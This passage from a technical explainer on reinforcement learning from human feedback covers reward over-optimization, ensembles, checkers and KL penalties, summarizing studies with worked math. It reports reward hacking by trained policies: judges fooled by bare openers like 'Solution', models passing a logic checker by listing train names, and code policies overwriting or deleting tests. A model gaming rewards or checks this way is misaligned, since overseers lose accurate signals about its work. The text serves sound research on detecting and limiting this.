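Its summaries still conveyed roughly what each post was about. One about a broken refrigerator began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair". Most of the published samples followed the same template, with a run of question marks in the middle and a plea such as "pls halp" at the end.

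Tests of the finished reward models hint at where the pleas came from. Stiennon and colleagues took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the reference summaries. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same size as the one behind the over-optimized policy, scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. The larger model did so only about a quarter of the time, but it was biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the improved version higher a little under two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

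A quirk like this does little harm while the policy writes ordinary summaries, because it affects few comparisons. It becomes serious when training has pushed the policy toward texts in which the quirk determines the score. ROUGE's agreement with labelers fell in a similar way, from about 57% on pairs of summaries from supervised models to about 50%, no better than chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. The reward models still agreed with labelers on up to 62% of those pairs.

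The same kind of curve appears with best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. Stiennon and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality again peaked as the number of samples grew. With ROUGE as the score, it peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models. At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from PPO and best-of-n sampling to be about equally good.

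### Fresh labels

One way to correct the reward model's score is to collect human labels on the policy's current outputs. In their *online* experiments, Ziegler and colleagues sent the policy's latest outputs to labelers throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. In the *offline* version, labelers judged only the starting model's texts. When both versions used 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the online model's summary to the offline model's on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, although the paper's introduction gives 71% for the posts. Online labels made no clear difference for the style tasks, probably because a reward model needs few examples to recognize a cheerful tone.

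Online collection was difficult to run because a fault in labeling, reward-model training or policy training stopped all three. By the time the system identified a poor labeler, the reward model had already been trained on some of that person's answers. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected labels in large batches, each including summaries from newer policies, and retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. They didn't compare this directly with online collection.

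Ackermann and colleagues avoid new labels by reweighting the old ones. In the reward model's loss, each comparison between a preferred text $y_w$ and a rejected text $y_l$ receives the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

When the reward model is retrained, a comparison counts four times as much if both of its texts have become twice as likely since the start, and a quarter as much if both have become half as likely. This makes the retrained reward model most accurate on the kinds of text the policy now tends to produce. In tests on summarization and chatbot answers, this method outperformed standard PPO. But old labels can help only if they cover texts similar to the policy's new ones. If no labeled summary ends in "pls halp", the reward model can't learn that people dislike that ending, however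 the labels are weighted.

### Several reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust a text on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, varying only the random initialization of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the scores by taking the average, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Suppose one of the five greatly overrates text A, while all five agree on text B:

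| Text | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The average favors A, so a policy could still exploit the faulty model. The other two rules favor B.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judges to measure true quality cheaply. The models in the ensemble, which had 44 million parameters in the main tests, learned from the large model's preferences. In some experiments, the researchers mislabeled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. The two cautious rules showed no over-optimization with best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, but the plain average still over-optimized when labels were noisy. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final result by up to about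 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and that larger penalty noticeably lowered the final quality.

Using the lowest of the five reward models' scores protects against an error only if at least one model doesn't make that error. All five had the same pretraining and labels, so they would probably share any systematic bias in the labels. If labelers favor copied sentences, all five models will learn to score them higher.

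### Judges and checkers

When a task has definite answers, developers can replace the learned reward model with a program that checks them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, and the model's large gains on AIME problems show that the reward reflected real ability. A policy has little to exploit when the program only compares its answer with the correct number, but it has more when a language model does the checking or when the program checks only part of the task.

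In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a collapsed training run in which they discovered that the policy was being rewarded for responses that contained no answer. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently marked correct.

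They then gave such strings to a range of judges. The table shows how often each judge accepted them on a set of factual and commonsense questions.

| Judge | "Solution" | "Thought process:" | A single colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.2% | 67.0% | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0% | 11.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.2% | 28.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude 4 | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Retrained seven-billion-parameter judge | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

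The larger Qwen model was much easier to fool than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues trained the judge in the last row on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut to its first sentence and labeled as wrong. The judge still agreed closely with people on real answers. But these tests used ten fixed strings, and a policy in training may find others.

Policies can also exploit a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two graders with a panel of reference models. The better grader agreed with the panel 92% of the time. When it supplied the reward, the panel still rejected 15–21% of the criteria that the grader newly marked as met during training on medical questions, and 19–28% on science questions. Neither share trended upward, so the better grader limited the problem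 but did not eliminate it.

Models can exploit even a reliable checking program if it checks too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), Helff, Delfosse and colleagues gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a logical rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested only whether the answer labeled the given trains correctly, so some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passed the check without stating any rule. GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule that mentioned particular cars.

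Helff and colleagues detected these answers by renaming the trains and cars and testing each answer again, which breaks a list of names but not a real rule. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models never produced such lists. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many ways besides their training rewards, so a controlled experiment is better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same starting model, one with the original checker and the other with the renaming test. The first copy increasingly earned reward for answers that failed the renaming test, and the second hardly ever did.

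In programming, the reward often comes from a test suite, a set of small programs that run the model's code and check the results. Models have passed by overwriting the tests, deleting checks or ending the program early. Incorrect code can also pass without any tampering. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts to fix software bugs, taken from the data used to fine-tune a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report described. Many of these were probably honest mistakes, but a reward based on the same tests would reinforce them.

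Tests added as a remedy need checking too. In the same audit, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models failed when run on the correct fix. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends attacking a checker with many odd inputs before training and comparing strict and lenient versions of it. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) reports that developers have added a learned reward model or a language-model judge to checkers of instruction following. This uses more memory and computation, and it brings back a learned score that a policy can exploit.

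Developers can't rely on training records to find such errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record can be insufficient to determine what share of answers is correct. If a checker accepts two different answers, the record looks the same whether both are right or only one is. The paper proposes auditing some answers independently and using the results to correct the updates. In simple simulated tasks, this reduced exploitation and increased correctness.

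### When a checker's errors spread

Researchers disagree about whether training amplifies a checker's errors or only preserves the mistakes a model already makes. Some experiments found that noise in up to 20% of the checker's decisions hardly mattered, while others found that a small amount of cheating in the starting model grew rapidly. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) proposes that the outcome depends on whether the errors are the same from prompt to prompt.

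In theory, the best policy under a reward and a KL penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and a wrong but accepted answer 5% of the time, both get the same factor and the ratio stays at eight to one. In practice, all prompts share one set of parameters, so when the checker accepts a wrong answer on one prompt, that answer becomes more likely on other prompts too, and when the checker rejects it, it becomes less likely.

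Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model and 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to every problem, so its error rate stayed constant while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the proportion rose to 16.0% on average, and accuracy ended at 84.0%.

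The rise to 16.0% is uncertain, because the ten runs ended between 2% and 56%, and half of them finished below the starting share. At three times the learning rate, all ten runs amplified the shared error. The contrast between shared and separate errors was more robust and appeared at every learning rate where training converged.

Two fixes to the checker that removed the same number of errors could lead to final accuracies up to 38 points apart, depending on which errors they removed. A judge that accepts "Solution" as an answer to most questions therefore needs repair more urgently than a test suite with the same number of unrelated gaps.

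## The KL penalty

Fresh labels, ensembles and stricter checkers are meant to make the reward more accurate. The KL penalty leaves the reward's errors in place but subtracts more from the policy's score the further it moves from its starting point, so the policy gains less from exploiting distant errors. An early use of the penalty with sequence models was to compose melodies.

### Melodies and chatbots

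Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of their notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. They wrote a reward from rules of music theory, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. Such rules are only a partial account of good music, so they also kept a frozen copy of the original network, $\rho$, and maximized

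$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)]}{c} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

A larger constant $c$ keeps the new network closer to the old one. Here $\rho$ is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

Excessive repetition almost disappeared. For comparison, the researchers trained one network on the rules alone. The original network gave that network's notes a typical probability of 0.026, which is what it would give to notes picked at random from the 38 possible actions. The networks tied to the frozen copy kept more of what the original had learned from real songs, and listeners preferred their melodies to the original's. The listening test didn't include the network trained on rules alone, so it doesn't show how much the frozen copy improved the music.

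*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the same objective to chatbots with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. The chatbots learned from 14,232 recorded exchanges and could not try out new replies during training. The reward combined signs that the person was enjoying the conversation, such as cheerful or long replies, with a bonus for asking questions. Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always wrote the maximum of 30 tokens. People who talked to it gave it a total of 11.9 on five seven-point scales, compared with 14.0 to 14.7 for three versions with the penalty. But even those versions did not get better quality ratings than the model they had started from, so the penalty mostly prevented damage from a poor reward.

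### The penalized reward and its controller

Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from these two papers and combined it with PPO and a learned reward model. Their policy maximizes

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so a program can charge each token separately:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

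The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the usual arrangement, with the score at the end of the text and the penalty spread over its tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, sampling a token whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.069, while sampling one whose probability has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05 raises it by the same amount. The penalty can't raise a policy's reward on average, because the KL divergence is never negative.

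Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target distance and let a controller adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

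Suppose the target KL divergence is 10 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) and the policy's current divergence is 15. The relative error is 0.5, but the controller caps it at 0.2 and raises $\beta$ by 2%. If the divergence stays at 15 nats, $\beta$ doubles in 35 updates. When the divergence is below the target, the controller lowers $\beta$ in the same way.

The KL target was 10 nats for cheerful continuations and 6 for descriptive ones. Ten nats over 24 tokens means a typical sampled token is about 1.5 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference model. For summaries, $\beta$ was fixed at 0.03 on Reddit posts and 0.1 on news articles.

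### The best policy under the penalty

The objective has an exact optimum. For one prompt, define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log \pi^*(y) - \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right] = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

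$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the last divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It multiplies each text's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies. An ordinary reply has a probability of 0.899 and a reward of 0, and a good one has a probability of 0.1 and a reward of 1. The third is an exploit that people would find worthless, with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 3. At $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward, gives 0.899, $0.1e \approx 0.272$ and $0.001e^3 \approx 0.020$. These sum to 1.191, so the exploit's share is $0.020/1.191$, or about 1.7%.

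| $\beta$ | KL divergence | Ordinary reply | Good reply | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 89.9% | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.10 | 75.5% | 22.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 44.0% | 36.2% | 19.8% |
| 0.2 | 6.85 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 99.5% |

As the penalty is loosened, the good reply first becomes more likely and then nearly disappears, the same rise and fall as in the over-optimization curve. The exploit is $0.01\,e^{2/\beta}$ times as likely as the good reply, so it becomes the more likely of the two once $\beta$ drops below about 0.43. The switch is abrupt because $\beta$ is in the exponent.

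The penalty depends only on probabilities, so if the starting model wrote an excellent reply one time in a thousand, the penalty would discourage it as strongly as a bad reply with the same probabilities.

Training often stops well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward by sampling many continuations from the reference and weighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training continuations, their policy's reward was still significantly below that estimate, and more training closed most of the gap. When the coefficient is small, the optimum hardly restrains the policy, so the outcome depends mainly on how far training gets. At $\beta = 0.02$, OpenAI's default for InstructGPT, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's probability by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, before rescaling.

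### Fluency, variety and a valid reward

Ziegler and colleagues expected the penalty to serve several purposes, including keeping text fluent and on topic. They asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty for coherence. Without the penalty, the policy wrote gibberish that scored extremely well.

Another job was to preserve variety. Splitting the penalty into two terms shows how it does this:

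$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)} = \beta \log \rho(y) - \beta \log \pi(y)$$

The $\log \rho$ term favors texts that are likely under the reference model, which helps fluency. The $-\log \pi$ term averages to the policy's entropy, so it rewards variety. *Sequence Tutor* tested a version with only the $\log \rho$ term, whose best policy always picks the same note in the same context. Listeners still liked its melodies about as much as those from the best version with both terms, perhaps because the program added randomness back when generating them.

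The penalty was also meant to keep the policy producing text that the reward model can score accurately. This is the least certain of its three effects, because KL divergence doesn't measure a reward model's accuracy. A policy can diverge a lot by changing its wording in ways that don't affect the score, and it can exploit an error in the reward model with a small, targeted change that adds little divergence. One coefficient controls all three effects, and a value high enough to keep text fluent may be too low to prevent such exploits.

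### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty changes the goal of training. Without it, the optimal policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring text, which they call distribution collapse. A more accurate reward or better exploration wouldn't prevent this, because even a perfect reward has a maximum. The collapse matters when users want varied answers or want a model's probabilities to reflect its uncertainty.

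With the penalty, the formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model $\rho$ is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example at $\beta = 1$, the exploit has a prior of 0.1%, its evidence is about 20 times that of the ordinary reply, and its posterior is 1.7%. Maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This is variational inference, a way of approximating a posterior.

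This separates defining a target distribution from choosing a method to approximate it. The target needn't involve a numerical reward. To stop a chatbot from swearing, for example, a developer could give every text with a swear word a probability of zero and leave the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. The method needn't be reinforcement learning either, since the developer could discard unacceptable samples and draw again.

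Korbak and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty works because it minimizes divergence, not because it maximizes reward. They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the penalty, while a related method that isn't reinforcement learning gets comparable results by minimizing a different divergence.

The argument is strongest where the starting model's variety is worth keeping. If a mathematics problem has one correct answer, there is little reason to preserve the model's spread of wrong ones. A developer who wants variety could also reward it directly. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$. The account also treats the reward as evidence, so every error in the reward carries over to the posterior. At $\beta = 0.2$, the exploit's 99.5% share is calculated correctly, but from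 a faulty reward.

### InstructGPT's coefficients and Gao's laws

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, it varied the penalty coefficient $\beta$ and had people rate the results. Ratings were poor at 0 and at 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02. PPO also lowered scores on several standard language benchmarks. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this drop persisted even at $\beta = 2$, where the reward fell sharply. Mixing pretraining text into the updates was much better at reducing the drop.

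In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) reported a result that seems to contradict the ratings. Like Coste and colleagues, they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They used this six-billion-parameter model to label 100,000 pairs of texts for training smaller reward models, and then to measure the true quality of policies optimized against those smaller models.

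Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The true score, measured from the starting point, followed two simple laws:

$$\text{best-of-}n\text{: } R = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning: } R = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Each method has its own fitted constants $a$ and $b$. Roughly, $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the harm from over-optimization. In the reinforcement learning law, the score peaks when $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. It returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times larger, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, for example, the score reaches its maximum of 1.36 at a divergence of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at 55 nats.

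Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ law using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so policies could move further before quality declined. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both scores peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in nearly all of their reinforcement learning runs. When they added one, the true score still depended only on the policy's distance from its starting point. At a given distance, the penalty raised the small reward model's score but not the true score, which widened the gap between them. The penalty also made the policy settle sooner, and its effect on true quality resembled that of stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive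 to training settings.

Both findings can be right because the studies made different comparisons. OpenAI compared finished models, and a larger coefficient leaves a finished model closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal distances. On the example curve, suppose a strong penalty stops a policy at $d = 0.5$, where the true score is 0.67, a moderate penalty stops one at 2.7, where it is 1.36, and a run without a penalty reaches 7.4, where it is 0. A sweep over $\beta$ would then favor a moderate value, even though the penalty doesn't raise the score at any given distance. The studies would conflict only if people preferred a penalized policy to an unpenalized one at the same distance, and OpenAI's sweep didn't test that.

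A penalty may still be more practical than stopping early, since it lets training level off. But either way, someone has to measure true quality to choose $\beta$ or decide when to stop.

A weak penalty may not stop the policy before it starts reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model against a judge that gives scores without reasoning first. Reward hacking, as measured by a stronger judge, was similar at every coefficient from 0 to 0.1. Coste and colleagues had needed a larger coefficient, 0.2, which reduced quality somewhat.

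Gao's law also suggests why fresh labels help. If developers split training into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model after each, the final score is higher by $b\,d \log k$ than with a single reward model, assuming the constants stay the same and the stages' distances add up to $d$. Gao and colleagues derived this from the law but did not test it.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

Whether any KL penalty can be enough depends on how often very large reward errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the measured reward as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

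To see why the tail matters, suppose the starting policy sometimes writes a text that the reward overrates by $t$ points. A new policy writes such texts with probability $1/t$ and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about one point. The KL divergence this requires depends on how rare the texts were:

| Size of the error, $t$ | KL if the original chance was $1/t^2$ | KL if it was $e^{-t}$ |
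|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.0008 | 1.00 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the KL penalty shrinks toward zero as the errors get larger. In the last row, the new policy behaves normally 99.99% of the time, so its true quality hardly changes, but the reward rises by one point. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A controller that holds the divergence at a target would not prevent this either.

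The penalty works much better when the errors are light-tailed. If they are also independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate it. For instance, a verbose answer may be both less useful and more overrated.

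They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for ordinary model-written text looked light-tailed, though a test with random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings found only ones that would require a large KL divergence. Writing the best of them 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so the catastrophic case seems unlikely for these models. A reward limited to a fixed range, such as 0 or 1 from an answer checker, rules it out, but a policy can still exploit the checker's ordinary mistakes.

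### Reasoning models without the penalty

Several reasoning recipes in 2025 dropped the penalty. *DAPO* and Dr. GRPO omit the KL term from their objectives, and *UloRL* follows DAPO in doing so.

One argument for dropping the KL penalty applies when the reward comes from a program that checks final answers. Unlike a learned reward model, such a program does not become less reliable as the policy drifts, so there is less reason to keep the policy close to its start.

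Long reasoning also makes the penalty for drift large. If a 10,000-token answer differs from the reference by an average of 0.05 nats per token, the total is 500 nats. Even with $\beta = 0.001$, the penalty is then 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. Training is supposed to teach the model to reason in ways the starting model rarely does, and the penalty discourages that change. *RAGEN-2* found that the penalty can also dominate the update on prompts whose answers all score the same. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model on every text.

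The penalty can also preserve a model's reasoning without preserving its final answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without known answers, which rewards a response for agreeing with the majority of its group. The model can score well by always giving the same final answer. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a short final answer increases it far less than changing the reasoning does. The paper argues that this steers the policy toward a fixed answer with nearly unchanged reasoning.

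In these recipes, other mechanisms served the penalty's purposes. The checker reduced the need to protect the reward, and DAPO loosened the upper clipping limit to preserve variety. PPO-style clipping still limited each update, but it compares the policy with the recent version that wrote the texts, so it slows the policy's drift without limiting the total distance. Gao and colleagues noticed that PPO's limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they could not explain why.

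### Estimators, rewards and losses

Developers who keep the penalty have to estimate it from sampled texts. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the two common estimators. With $u_t$ as the reference's probability for a sampled token divided by the policy's, they are

$$\text{K1}_t = -\log u_t \qquad\qquad \text{K3}_t = u_t - 1 - \log u_t$$

K1 is the log-ratio in Ziegler's formula. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample and is never negative. Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. K1 is 0.47 when the policy samples A and −0.92 when it samples B, while K3 is 0.10 for A and 0.58 for B. Weighted by the policy's probabilities, both average 0.19, the true divergence.

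An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. The gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta k(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[k(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

Training uses only the second part if the estimate $k$ is subtracted from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If the estimate is in the loss instead, as in GRPO, automatic differentiation computes only the first part. In the two-token example, the correct gradient with respect to A's logit is 0.22, and training moves against it, which lowers A's probability toward the reference. The table gives the average gradient for each choice and what Shah and colleagues saw when they trained language models.

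| Estimator | Where it goes | Gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.22 | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | −0.08 | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | 0.30 | Stable |

When K1 is in the loss, its gradient averages to zero and only adds noise. K3 in the reward has the wrong sign here. The penalty is largest for B, the token that the policy has made too rare, so it discourages the policy from sampling the token it should make more likely. K3 in the loss pushes the policy in the right direction, but its average gradient is that of a different quantity, the KL divergence from the reference to the policy at each token.

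Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. At $\beta = 0.05$, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on both models. The average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. They recommend K1 in the reward as the default, although GRPO's version is more popular. Part of K1's lead could come from a weaker penalty, since the same $\beta$ may not penalize equally in both versions. In the example, K3 in the loss pulls harder toward the reference, and in both stable versions a smaller $\beta$ gave better accuracy.

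### The penalty's return

The same study found that the penalty can also stabilize asynchronous training. Large systems often train this way, with one set of machines generating texts from an older policy while another set updates the current one. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on number puzzles, using texts from policies up to 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.005 stabilized it, with either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. The evidence is purely experimental, because none of the four versions of the penalty gives a correct gradient when the texts come from an older policy.

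Work from 2026 often measures drift from a recent policy instead of the original model. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so there was no sensible starting model to stay close to. Its version of GRPO penalized distance from the policy that had generated the current batch, with a coefficient of 0.04. Without this penalty, errors increased during training when the reward came only at the end. According to the paper, the advantages describe the policy that generated the texts, and become misleading if repeated updates on the same batch move the model too far from it. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, also penalizes distance from the old policy.

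A penalty of this kind limits how fast the policy moves. *Reference resets* fall between the two designs. The reference stays fixed for a while, and then the current policy replaces it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a fixed reference and a shrinking coefficient, $\beta/i$ in round $i$. If every round reaches its optimum, the two schemes have the same target, because each reset multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again:

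$$\pi_i(y) \propto \pi_{i-1}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} \propto \rho(y)\, e^{i\, r(y)/\beta}$$

Resets nevertheless did better than the shrinking coefficient, which did better than a constant one. The paper's explanation is that resets keep the policy near the good region it found in the previous round. The result counts against the view that a KL penalty is only ever a way of stopping early, since the route to the target made a difference.

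Resets don't make a faulty reward safe, though. In the three-reply example with $\beta = 1$, the exploit's share is 1.7% after the first round. If the reward stays the same and every round reaches its optimum, the fifth round has the same target as a single round with $\beta = 0.2$, and the exploit's share rises to 99.5%.

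## Limiting each update and matching the sampler to the trainer

A KL penalty restrains how far a policy moves over a whole run, and PPO also restrains how far it moves on a single batch of texts. Generating text is slow, so most systems make several updates from each batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over every batch of 512 or 1,024 texts. *DAPO* samples 16 answers to each of 512 prompts and splits them across 16 updates.

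### Why reusing a batch is risky

The REINFORCE gradient is an average over texts from the current policy, but after one update the batch comes from an older policy. If a mediocre text scored well by luck, four updates on it change the policy about as much as four separate successes would, although there was only one.

Importance sampling, the weighting by probability ratios described earlier, corrects part of this problem. The weight on each token is

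$$r_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If a token's probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.2, the current policy would write it twice as often as the old policy that generated the batch, so the token gets a weight of 2. But the current policy would also reach some prefixes more often than the old one, and this weight doesn't correct for that. A full correction would multiply the weights of all the tokens, and in a long text that product can be enormous or close to zero. Weighting tokens separately is therefore a reasonable approximation only while the two policies stay close.

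### PPO's clipped objective

PPO removes the incentive to move a token's ratio far from 1. With $\hat{A}_t$ as the estimated advantage, it maximizes the average over tokens of

$$\min\left(r_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\;\; \mathrm{clip}\left(r_t(\theta),\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon\right)\hat{A}_t\right)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of the range. The usual $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, which gives four cases:

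| Advantage | Ratio | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below 1.2 | Training raises its probability |
| Positive | Above 1.2 | No gradient |
| Negative | Above 0.8 | Training lowers its probability |
| Negative | Below 0.8 | No gradient |

Taking the minimum preserves the gradient when an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction. If the ratio for a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.5, the unclipped term is $0.5\hat{A}_t$ and the clipped term is $0.8\hat{A}_t$. PPO uses the smaller, unclipped term, so training can still raise the token's probability.

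Even with clipping, one large step can push a token's probability ratio past the limit, and updates to other tokens can move it further because all contexts share the same parameters. At the first update on a batch, every ratio is 1, so the gradient is the same as REINFORCE's. According to Manning's *Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of a chapter in Lambert's textbook, clipping therefore often has no effect in systems that take only one gradient step per batch.

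### Asymmetric clipping

A limit on the ratio affects unlikely tokens much more than likely ones. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising a token's probability from 0.01 improves the objective only up to 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping doesn't restrict its rise. The same is true of every token that starts above about 0.83.

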